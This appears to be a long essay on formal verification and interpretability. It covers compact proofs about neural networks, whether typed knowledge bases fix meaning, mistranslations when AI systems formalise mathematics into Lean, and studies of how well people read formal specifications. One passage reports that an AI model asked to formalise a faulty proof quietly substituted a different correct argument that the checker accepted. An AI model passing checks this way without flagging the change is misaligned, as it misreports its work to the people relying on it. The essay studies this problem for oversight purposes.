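Jason Gross, a developer of Coq whom Filan interviewed in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, uses proofs to measure how well researchers understand a network. Each proof establishes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The better someone understands the network, the shorter the proof can be and the closer the bound can be to the true accuracy. By length, Gross means roughly the time it takes to check the proof, not to find it.

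Someone who doesn't understand a network can still prove its accuracy by running it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. Running a perfect network on half of the inputs takes half as long and proves an accuracy of at least 50 per cent. By this measure, an explanation of the network is useful if it leads to a better trade-off between proof length and proven accuracy than simply running the network does.

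Gross and his colleagues tried this on a very small transformer that returns the largest of several numbers. A list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 64⁴ possibilities, or about 17 million, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. A proof can avoid checking them all by using only the fact that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, and treating everything else as error. The length of the proof then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and 64³ is only about 262,000.

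Even shorter proofs run into what Gross calls structureless noise. Almost all of the attention mechanism in this network depends only on the size of each number, and the rest looks like small random values. Gross thinks deleting these values would improve the network, but a proof about the original network has to show that they never add up to something harmful.

Suppose 100 of these values affect a comparison, and each is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and independent, the total will usually be within about 0.2 of zero, but it could be as large as 1. If the largest number in the comparison exceeds the next largest by 0.5, the network will almost certainly be right, but a proof that uses only the size of each value can't rule out an error. To do that, it would have to calculate how the values combine, which would make it longer. In larger networks, nonlinear steps between the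 layers can make this take nearly as much computation as running the network on every input.

Gross describes several possible remedies, including training the network further to suppress the noise and accepting a probabilistic argument based on a sample of the values. Neither of these removes the harder kind of noise, which comes from components that are useless for one answer but essential for another.

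He is also trying to build proofs from crosscoders, a type of sparse autoencoder used to find features across several layers at once. The method is to assume that the features explain the network perfectly, then calculate how wrong this assumption could be. If the features combine in complicated ways, the guarantee weakens or the proof gets longer, which shows researchers where their explanation is incomplete.

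This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, and it could also be used to grade explanations that AI produces. But it measures how much an explanation shortens a computer's work, and a proof that a computer can check quickly may still depend on thousands of features that no person has learned to recognise.

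## What a type checker cannot say about meaning

A proof about a neural network may depend on features that nobody recognises, but the entries in a typed knowledge base usually have names like FatherOf or Creditworthy. The fifth premise is that these names mean what an inspector takes them to mean. Type checking provides no evidence for this, because consistently renaming the entries wouldn't change the result.

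### The family under other names

Here is the family knowledge base from Coq with every name replaced:

```
a, b, c, d : K

w1 : R b a
w2 : S c b
w3 : T d a
```

K replaces Person, and R, S and T replace HusbandOf, MotherOf and FatherOf. The composite query for Malia's father becomes a search for the R of the S of c. Coq finds b with witness w2, then a with witness w1, in the same steps as before.

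The same is true of any typed knowledge base. Let ρ be a renaming that applies to all the declarations at once and gives different names to different constants. Then

```
Γ ⊢ t : A    if and only if    ρ(Γ) ⊢ ρ(t) : ρ(A)
```

This is because typing rules compare names only to see whether they are the same. To check w3, Coq looks up the declaration of T, finds that it takes two terms of type K, and confirms that d and a have that type. Replacing FatherOf with T everywhere doesn't change the result of any of these comparisons, so a correct derivation for the original knowledge base can be converted line by line into one for the renamed version, and vice versa.

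The new names can also be ordinary words. Suppose K is the type of a firm's employees, R b a means that b shares an office with a, S c b means that c's mentor is b, and T d a means that d reports to a. The query then returns the person who shares an office with c's mentor. Coq accepts this knowledge base just as it accepts the family one.

### Swapped arguments and finer types

FatherOf sasha barack means that Barack is Sasha's father, but the order of the arguments is only a convention. Someone who reads the entry as "Sasha is the father of Barack" might add the next fact the wrong way round. Coq would accept FatherOf barack sasha, because both arguments have type Person. It would reject swapped arguments in a relation between a person and an amount of money, because their types differ.

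More detailed types can catch the swap. Suppose that a function called born gives each person's year of birth, and that the knowledge base stores its facts about fathers as a list of entries of this type:

```
FatherEntry = Σchild:Person. Σfather:Person.
              (born father + 12 ≤ born child)
```

Each entry now needs a proof that the father is at least 12 years older than the child. Barack's birth year is 1961 and Sasha's is 2001. The correct entry requires 1973 ≤ 2001, which the checker can confirm by calculation. The swapped entry requires 2013 ≤ 1961, which has no proof.

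Michelle, whose birth year is 1964, could still appear as Sasha's father, so the author might also require the father to have type Man. The table shows what each version accepts:

| Claim | Two people | Ages added | Ages and Man added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasha's father is Barack | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Barack's father is Sasha | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Sasha's father is Michelle | accepts | accepts | rejects |
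| Sasha's father is Joe Biden | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last error remains because Biden is a man and old enough. Requiring a birth certificate could exclude him if the certificate was copied correctly. The finer types also introduce new names, such as born and Man, which can be renamed too. The age conditions would fit a firm in which every mentor joined at least 12 years before the person they advise.

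### What a reader learns without the names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised the careless use of suggestive names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He called this mistake "wishful mnemonics", which Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026) defines as giving program components intuitive names without evidence that the names apply. Ireson-Paine mentions, in an article with the same title as McDermott's essay, that McDermott admitted making such mistakes himself.

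The criticism suggests testing a typed knowledge base by replacing its names with arbitrary symbols and checking what a reader can still learn from it. The renamed family is only half comprehensible, because a reader can trace the answer a to w2 and w1 and predict the answers to other queries, but can't say what any entry is about.

Some definitions pass the test much better:

```
z : N
s : N → N
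g : N → N → N

g x z      =  x
g x (s y)  =  s (g x y)
```

Someone with a little mathematical training can recognise g as addition if N is an inductive type whose terms come only from z and s. For instance, g (s (s z)) (s z) becomes s (g (s (s z)) z) and then s (s (s z)), which corresponds to 2 + 1 = 3. The equations contain all the information that the names 0, successor and plus would have given the reader.

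A knowledge base that fails this test may still have accurate names, but an inspector has to trust that they were chosen well. In a learned knowledge base, the names may come from a language model, like the one that wrote LILO's faulty descriptions.

### Can enough relations fix a meaning?

The equations for g fix its meaning, and a large enough knowledge base might do the same for FatherOf if, as structuralists hold, a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. With only three facts, T could easily mean "reports to", but that reading becomes hard to believe when the facts cover a million people, each of whom has exactly one T, who is always a man and at least 12 years older. Relations can therefore rule out many misunderstandings.

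Typing rules don't rule out every wrong interpretation of the symbols. Suppose the rules are that everyone has exactly one father, who is a man, and exactly one mother, who is a woman. Swapping "father" with "mother" and "man" with "woman" leaves these rules unchanged, so a reader who knows only the rules can't tell which symbol means which. Adding the rule that only women give birth would help, but only if the reader already knew which symbol meant giving birth.

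The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Any collection with the right number of objects can have any given structure. For example, we can label four cups a, b, c and d, and define R as the relation that holds only between b and a, S as the one that holds only between c and b, and T as the one that holds only between d and a. The cups then satisfy every fact in the family knowledge base. These relations are strange, but nothing in the knowledge base excludes them.

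This doesn't matter to a mathematician who uses g to add, because anything with the structure of the natural numbers will do, but a bank auditor needs to know that an entry is about Ana's debts and not something else with the same pattern. Some symbols must therefore be connected to the world through a sensor, a document or a person's declaration. Once an auditor has confirmed what a few symbols refer to, the relations between symbols help the auditor interpret the others.

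### Translating sentences into types

The same problem arises whenever someone translates an ordinary sentence into a formal one. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. An AI system has to formalise the statement that there are infinitely many odd numbers, but writes "prime" instead of "odd". The new statement is also true, so Lean's type checker can correctly accept a proof of it, even though it is not the statement the system was asked to formalise.

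Proofs can change in translation too. In another of their examples, they gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which does not support the original proof.

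Bastounis and colleagues blame the usual procedure, in which an AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. This procedure tests whether the final proof establishes the theorem, but not whether it follows the argument the system was supposed to translate. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way. The system found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to formalise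 and verify it in Lean.

This produced two texts, a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But even the paper, the version meant for people, is difficult to read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano as saying that its 166 pages are "not written for humans".

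Bastounis and colleagues compared the two texts and found that they don't match. One difference is in a lemma that limits the size of a function, the output, in terms of another function, the input. To control the first m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The difference comes from the following calculation:

1. Both proofs split the input into waves with different frequencies k.
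2. The step from input to output can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further |k|ᵐ.
3. If m + 4 derivatives of the input are under control, each wave in the input shrinks at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Its contribution to the output is then at most about |k|ᵐ⁺¹ × |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ = |k|⁻³.
4. Contributions of this size have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof controls one more derivative and gets |k|⁻⁴, which also has a finite sum.

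The Lean theorem doesn't prove the paper's lemma, which is stronger because it assumes less about the input, though nothing here suggests that the lemma is false.

The other difference is in the bound on a term involving pressure. The paper's bound uses one measure of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference changes from place to place, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it. The Lean proof also avoids a theorem that the paper cites from earlier literature.

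Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper's proof is correct, but they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. From a preliminary examination, they also expect mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

OpenAI's description of the Lean code is compatible with much of this. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page that accompanies the code, presents it as a formalisation of the papers' "results" and lists the main theorems. If the formal versions of those theorems match the official problem, proving a lemma differently from the paper doesn't weaken them. The criticism applies to anyone who infers that the paper's argument must also be correct. It matters most to people who want to learn from the proof, because they will read the paper's version, which differs from what Lean checked.

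Bastounis and colleagues argue that if we translated the finished Lean proof back into English and published that, somebody would still have to check the new translation, which is the same task in the other direction.

### A theorem about faithful translation

They also argue that no AI system can translate all mathematical texts faithfully. A textbook might contain a numbered list of polynomials and, for one of them, the problem of finding the values of n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then define n₀ as the smallest such value and r as 1/(n₀ + 1), and give the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

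The final equation is trivial, but n₀ may not exist. For example, if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function removes the textbook's mistake, because n₀ becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean verifies that 4 = 4.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether n₀ exists. This holds even for an algorithm with access to a device that solves the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. The task gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no translator can always either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists.

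The argument depends on what counts as a faithful translation. They assume that a translator has to find out whether n₀ exists before it can translate the sentence. With dependent types, the translator can instead make the assumption explicit. Let B(n) be the proposition that the equation has no solution for n. The definition of r can then take a proof that some such n exists as an argument:

```
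r     : (Σn:ℕ. B(n)) → ℚ
claim : Πh:(Σn:ℕ. B(n)). (r h + 1)² = (r h)² + 2·(r h) + 1
```

In words, if n₀ exists, then the equation holds. An inspector can see the condition in the type, and the system can list the existence of n₀ as a separate claim that still needs a proof. Together, the two statements express what the textbook says, even though the textbook takes existence for granted and the translation doesn't. Writing them down doesn't require knowing whether n₀ exists.

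The theorem also concerns a translator that must handle every polynomial and may never answer "I don't know". A useful system could leave difficult cases to a person. The result therefore doesn't indicate how often translations of real texts go wrong.

### Measured errors

A direct measurement would require experts to compare each sentence with its formal version. *LeanSide* (2026) comes fairly close. It evaluates a system that checks people's ordinary-language proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies, along with the generated code, and found 56 of the proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of these as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it misjudged 27 per cent of the correct proofs. In some of these cases, the system may have translated a step correctly but failed to prove it, so this figure isn't a rate of mistranslation.

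A much worse example comes from Meta, which claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The library had about 500,000 lines and 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader, Jack McCarthy, who looked at one book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements. He couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta's project included checks for faithfulness, but other AI systems did most of the checking. One reader's verdict on one book doesn't establish a general error rate, but it shows that the number of verified declarations may be a poor measure of how faithful a translation is.

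People also make such mistakes. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* formally states the seven Clay problems, without solutions. Its history records faults in the formulations of five of them. A September 2026 review found that two of these five, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, were stated so incompletely that a proof of the formal statement would not count as a solution.

### What an inspector must read

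Even when every proof passes, an inspector has to examine the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

The axioms are the easiest part to inspect, because Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the ones a proof uses. The Millennium repository permits three standard axioms and forbids `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept a file with a missing proof. In a knowledge base, the declared facts are assumptions too, so an inspector may have thousands to read.

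Definitions require more care. When Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, announced what appears to be an earlier version of the repository, experts quickly found several that didn't fit their names. One definition described a smooth geometric object with the field

```
is_smooth : Prop
```

Prop is Lean's type of propositions, so this field accepts any proposition, true or false. As the Lean developer Kim Morrison pointed out, a user could fill it with 1 + 1 = 3. The field should have required a proof that the object was smooth. Another definition, LinearOperator, was just the function type H → H, with no requirement that the function be linear. McDermott's criticism applies here, because a reader who saw L = H → H instead of the name LinearOperator would have noticed the problem at once.

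A faulty definition can make a famous problem trivial. P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Until September 2026, an error in the repository's encoding placed every problem in NP. Some problems have no algorithm at all and so can't be in P, which would have made P ≠ NP easy to prove. In the formal Hodge conjecture, the geometric objects had no points, so the statement was true simply because it had nothing to apply to.

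The statement can also be wrong when all the definitions are right. Joseph's corrected version of the Navier–Stokes problem was the statement that either all permitted initial conditions lead to smooth solutions or at least one does not. In classical logic this is an instance of "A or not A", so a Lean proof of it needs no facts about fluids. Solving the problem requires proving one of the two sides. Contributors removed such a statement from the repository in June 2026, but it returned in July and they removed it again in September.

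The amount of reading depends on what the inspector wants to know. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work. But the theorem itself fits in a short type:

```
Πa,b,c,n:ℕ. (a > 0) → (b > 0) → (c > 0) → (n > 2)
            → (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ) → ∅
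```

An inspector who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to read the list of axioms, the definitions of a few basic operations and a statement like this. Someone who knows Lean could probably do this in an hour. The Navier–Stokes theorem would take longer because its statement depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution.

A knowledge base has no single main theorem, because a later decision may depend on any of its entries. At two minutes each, reading the 45,000 declarations in Meta's library would take 1,500 hours, and an inspector would still have to compare them with the textbooks. Reading a random sample of 300 would take ten hours. If all 300 were correct, the inspector could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the declarations were wrong. But a rare error in a definition that thousands of other entries use can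 do great damage, so an inspector should read the most widely used definitions first and sample the rest.

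## Whether people can read formal representations

An inspector who reads the most widely used definitions and samples the rest still has to understand them. The sixth premise is that people can do this in a knowledge base as large as those AI systems learn. Researchers have mostly tested people on other formal languages, ordinary programs and mathematical proofs, so how well their findings apply here depends on how similar those are to typed knowledge.

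### Checking rules for a robot

Temporal logics are languages for describing how things change over time. In signal temporal logic, G means that a condition holds throughout a period, and F means that it holds at some point during the period. Several research groups have written programs that learn such formulas from data. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a formula from this research, which looks like this with shorter names for its parts:

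```
(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31)
C = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, v must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Most people could learn to produce this translation in a few minutes, but they still wouldn't know what the machine had learned.

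Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable. None of the papers had tested that claim on anyone except its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and verify systems. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a specification that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

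Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Those more familiar with formal methods tended to do better, although the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. Participants were also very confident, and were no less confident when they were wrong.

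When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Suppose a blue player starts at home, and the specification requires it to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. The player could meet the specification by walking to the flag and staying there, because it was already at home when the game started. Someone who pictures the player fetching the flag and bringing it back could miss this possibility.

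Practice might help, since the task was new to all the participants and formal methods experts don't usually check specifications by hand. But these specifications were short compared with what most real robots would need.

### Translating formulas into English and back

Linear temporal logic is simpler because it describes a sequence of states without clock times. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people understand it. The research began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the language, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

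They used answers from 90 students to develop their questions, then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some temporal logic, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. The three tasks were translating a formula into English, translating English into a formula, and deciding whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The table shows the share of wrong translations.

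| Task | 57 students (%) | 29 researchers (%) | 11 students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| English into formula | 47 | 28 | 47 |

In the task with sequences of states, Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 answers, or about 11 per cent.

When people wrote formulas, they most often left out "always". For example, the correct formula for "the green light is on whenever the red light is on" is always(Red → Green), but many people would write Red → Green, which restricts only the first state. When people read formulas, many misunderstood "until". "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the 57 students thought the red light could stay on forever. People also often described the right condition but placed it at the wrong time.

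These error rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in general, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had revealed many misconceptions in the first round. The difference between reading and writing is encouraging for inspection, since an inspector mainly reads. But translating a short formula is much easier than working out everything it permits, which participants had to do in the capture-the-flag experiment.

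### What carries over to dependent types

Temporal logic differs from dependent type theory in that its formulas don't have terms that serve as proofs. Many of the mistakes above also concern time, which a typed knowledge base may never represent, so they don't show that people will misread FatherOf sasha barack.

The failure to consider unwanted cases probably does carry over to type theory, because it doesn't depend on time. In the KOS-TL example, a reader could understand every symbol in the type QualifiedBatch but think only of the sensible case, as in the game, and so not notice that the type accepts a failed batch paired with an unrelated "Pass".

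People may also confuse statements that differ only in the order of "for all" and "there exists":

```
Πl:Loan. Σo:Officer. Approved o l
Σo:Officer. Πl:Loan. Approved o l
```

The first type means that some officer approved each loan, and the second means that a single officer approved all of them. Type theory at least makes both quantifiers explicit, so a reader doesn't have to notice an implied "always".

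A type checker could also help. Someone who suspects that QualifiedBatch is too permissive can submit the failed batch as a test and see that the type checker accepts it. But the reader has to think of the test first, which the participants in the game often failed to do.

### Type annotations in ordinary programs

The best evidence in favour of types comes from experiments with programmers. Unlike the temporal logic studies, these can compare the same code with and without types. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, a function for adding up debts might begin in either of these ways:

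```
function total(debts)
function total(debts: number[]): number
```

The second version shows that the function takes a list of numbers and returns a number. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (Flint, Dyer and Sharif, 2026) reviews earlier research in which static types, which a program can check before the code runs, shortened development time. Fischer and Hanenberg found that static types affected productivity even without code completion, the editor feature that suggests what to type next, so better suggestions can't explain the whole benefit.

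Flint and colleagues report that type annotations help even when nobody runs a type checker, which suggests that programmers gain something from reading them. Programmers who used typed functional languages told Lubin and Chasins that they treated types as documentation. Bogner and Merkel found TypeScript code more understandable than JavaScript code, though not significantly less prone to bugs. Endrikat and colleagues found that types helped more when the code also had explicit documentation, so types seem to complement explanations rather than replace them.

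Together, these findings support the claim that types can make unfamiliar code easier to work with. They are less direct evidence about inspection, because a programmer can finish a task sooner without understanding the program better.

Flint and colleagues tested reading more directly. They tracked the eye movements of 22 people, mostly undergraduates, who summarised four pieces of TypeScript code and looked for bugs in four others. Each piece had one version with type annotations and one without. Participants summarised the code correctly in 28 of 44 attempts with annotations and 28 of 44 without. They explained the bug correctly in 16 of 44 attempts with annotations and 15 of 44 without. They spent no more time on the relevant lines when annotations were present, and seldom looked back at them.

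Yet 23 of the 26 original participants said that annotations helped them understand code. People's impressions were a poor indicator of how much they benefited, as in Hase and Bansal's study of explanations.

The study had only 22 participants, ten of whom described themselves as inexperienced with TypeScript, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants may also have read annotations in brief glances or through peripheral vision, which the eye tracker would have missed. Still, the result weakens the idea that adding types to readable code reliably makes it easier to understand.

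The annotation `number[]` is also much simpler than most dependent types, which give the reader more information but take more effort to read. These experiments did not test whether the extra information is worth the effort.

### Learning to use a proof assistant

People who use Agda, Lean or Rocq read dependent types regularly, but most usability research concerns how they write proofs. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) describes a steep learning curve and notes that dependent type theory is new to most researchers. A user has to know Lean's library as well as its language to choose a good definition. Payor, who is developing his own dependently typed language, says representing things in today's languages is "clunky work" and finds Python much smoother than Lean or Agda. These are users' opinions rather than measurements.

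*What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts who use the verification tools F* and Verus, cites a month-long study of Coq users in which more than 75 per cent of proof attempts required changes to the original definitions or specifications. So even people who know a formal language well seldom write the right definition on the first try. The paper also cites a recent in-depth study of 30 Rocq and Lean users by Shi and colleagues.

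*ProofBuddy* (2023) lists vague error messages and difficulty moving between formal and pen-and-paper proofs among the obstacles for students using proof assistants. It also notes that there are many claims about the value of proof assistants in teaching but few rigorous studies. According to *QED at Large* (2020), users in 2014 focus groups preferred proof assistants that produced intuitive proofs with comprehensible steps.

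*LeanSide*, which translates students' proofs into Lean, provides one of the few measurements of reading. In 23 sessions, students who couldn't write Lean wrote linear algebra proofs in ordinary language. A component with no access to the student's text then translated the system's Lean version of each step back into ordinary language, so it couldn't repeat what the student had written. Students then judged whether the result was what they had meant.

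The students agreed with experts on 87 per cent of the steps that the system had translated faithfully and 83 per cent of those it had not. This is a good result for people who couldn't read the formal version, but false alarms would be common because most translations were faithful. Of the 1,155 steps that the experts could mark as right or wrong, the system had mistranslated 40. At these rates of agreement, students would catch about 33 mistranslations and wrongly object to about 145 faithful translations.

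These students knew what they had meant, an advantage that someone inspecting learned knowledge would not have. A learned entry has no author, so an inspector can't compare it with what its author intended.

Explaining failures was harder for the system. Experts judged that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps reflected the student's mistake. Lean often failed on a detail much smaller than the step the student had written, so a message about that detail made little sense to them. When all the steps were right but the proof was incomplete, messages based on Lean's errors were understandable in 3 of 13 cases, compared with 11 of 13 for hints based on lemmas that the researchers had matched to the course.

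### Turning a Lean file into a readable proof

Someone may have to do a lot of work before other people can read a formal proof produced by a machine. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, for a theorem proved by their company's system, AxiomProver. The system received the theorem in ordinary language and wrote a Lean statement and a proof of about 3,500 lines without human help.

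The theorem concerns the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of number theory. For almost every prime p, it rules out that p divides the numerator of any even-numbered Bernoulli number up to a limit a little below √p. The idea of the written proof is short:

1. Take the primes up to a large number X, and multiply together all the numerators that matter for them.
2. Apart from a few small primes, every exception to the theorem divides this product.
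3. A number of this size can't have very many different prime factors, so there can't be many exceptions.
4. As X grows, the exceptions become a vanishing share of the primes up to X.

Chen and colleagues report that the Lean proof didn't at first glance resemble the account in their paper. A Lean proof has to include every routine step, such as converting one kind of number to another or treating a special case separately. AxiomProver also used whatever lemmas were convenient, whether or not they showed why the theorem was true. More than 1,000 lines of the Lean proof establish a consequence of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that the paper only cites.

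To write the paper, Chen and colleagues had to understand the Lean file, reconstruct its main ideas, and decide which details a mathematician wouldn't need. They did this work without AI. They don't report how long it took, but it clearly required experts in the subject who could also read Lean.

In a separate run, AxiomProver showed that a certain constant in the theorem could always be 10. The paper includes this as a remark and refers readers to the Lean files for the proof. Readers can have good reason to believe the remark, but nobody has written an explanation of the proof for them.

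### Proofs that readers can try out

A formal proof can also help people read an ordinary one. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, built an interface that shows a written proof and keeps a Lean version of it hidden. Language models write the Lean version and link its steps to the sentences of the written proof. Readers can choose an example, see each step worked out for it, and click a statement to find the earlier steps it depends on.

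One of their theorems is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. A natural proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1). A reader who tries x = 5 gets 24 = 4 × 6, but x = 2 gives 3 = 1 × 3, and 3 is prime. The argument fails there because one factor is 1, so the reader can see why the theorem requires x to be greater than 2.

Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with this interface, and another pair with a written proof and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair and later answered questions from memory. In these comparisons, the interface had a clear advantage on every measure except the ordering of steps:

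| Measure | Explorable proof | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness of answers, out of 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Answers that referred to specific steps (%) | 38 | 11 |
| Steps put in the correct position (%) | 59.0 | 63.9 |

An instructor who didn't know which tool the students had used also compared their descriptions of the proofs. The instructor preferred the description written after using the interface in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90 per cent for the other.

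This is the strongest evidence here that a formal representation can help people understand something. But the students never had to read Lean, so the study doesn't show that they could. It also doesn't show that the formal proof was necessary, because a programmer could build a similar interface for x² − 1 with ordinary code. Students tried about 11 examples each with the interface but asked the chatbot fewer than three questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that being able to try examples quickly may explain the better results, although they argue that the formal proof made this possible.

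The proofs were short, and the study didn't test whether students remembered them later. The researchers also had to revise their instructions to the language model several times before it produced suitable material for one pair of theorems. They warn that readers may trust a wrong example because a formal proof backs it.

### Notation, size and missing explanation

Formal knowledge can be hard to read because the reader doesn't know the notation, there is too much to read, or nothing explains what an entry is for. Different tools address each problem.

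Replacing notation with ordinary words has had mixed results. In *LeanSide*, it let students check statements they couldn't have read in Lean. In the capture-the-flag experiment, it made people more comfortable but no more accurate. Words can also introduce mistakes. One language that Greenman and colleagues used expressed "in the next state" as "after", which some students misunderstood because of its everyday meaning. The researchers later changed it to "next_state", and their data suggest this helped.

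None of these studies shows that a tool makes a large body of formal knowledge readable. The results of the TypeScript experiment suggest how quickly size could become a problem. The table combines the versions with and without annotations:

| Program with a bug | Lines | People who explained the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hash table | 51 | 14 of 22 |
| Word counter | 88 | 13 of 22 |
| Search tree | 212 | 1 of 22 |
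| Debugger extension | 594 | 3 of 22 |

Both the bugs and the lengths differed, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but their longest specification had only 49 symbols. Neither study tested anything close to the size of a knowledge base with 100,000 entries. Chen and colleagues reduced 3,500 lines to a few pages, but they relied on their own expertise and on theorems their readers already knew.

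Tools have done the most to supply missing explanations. Besides the explorable proofs, one example is the interactive tool described in *ChameleonIDE* (2023), which helps programmers trace type errors in Haskell. Programmers who actively used its interactive features fixed errors faster than they did with error messages alone. But extra explanation doesn't always help. Kambhamettu and colleagues cite an earlier project, e-Proofs, which added visual annotations showing how the steps of a proof depended on one another. Students liked it, but researchers measured no improvement in their comprehension.

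### Readers and learned typed knowledge

None of these studies tested whether people can read typed knowledge that a machine has learned from data. The capture-the-flag experiment comes closest because it used temporal logic formulas, which other programs learn, but these are not typed entries. AxiomProver's file is typed and machine-made, but it proves a theorem that people supplied, and the only readers who described it work for the company that built the system.

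It wouldn't be hard to test, in a small experiment, whether types help programmers understand the functions in LILO's library. Researchers could give programmers some of these functions, show the types to only half of the participants, and ask what each function returns for a new scene. One question could be what the faulty function filter_objects_by_color returns when asked for red objects in a scene that has none. A programmer who trusted the name instead of understanding the code would wrongly expect an empty list.
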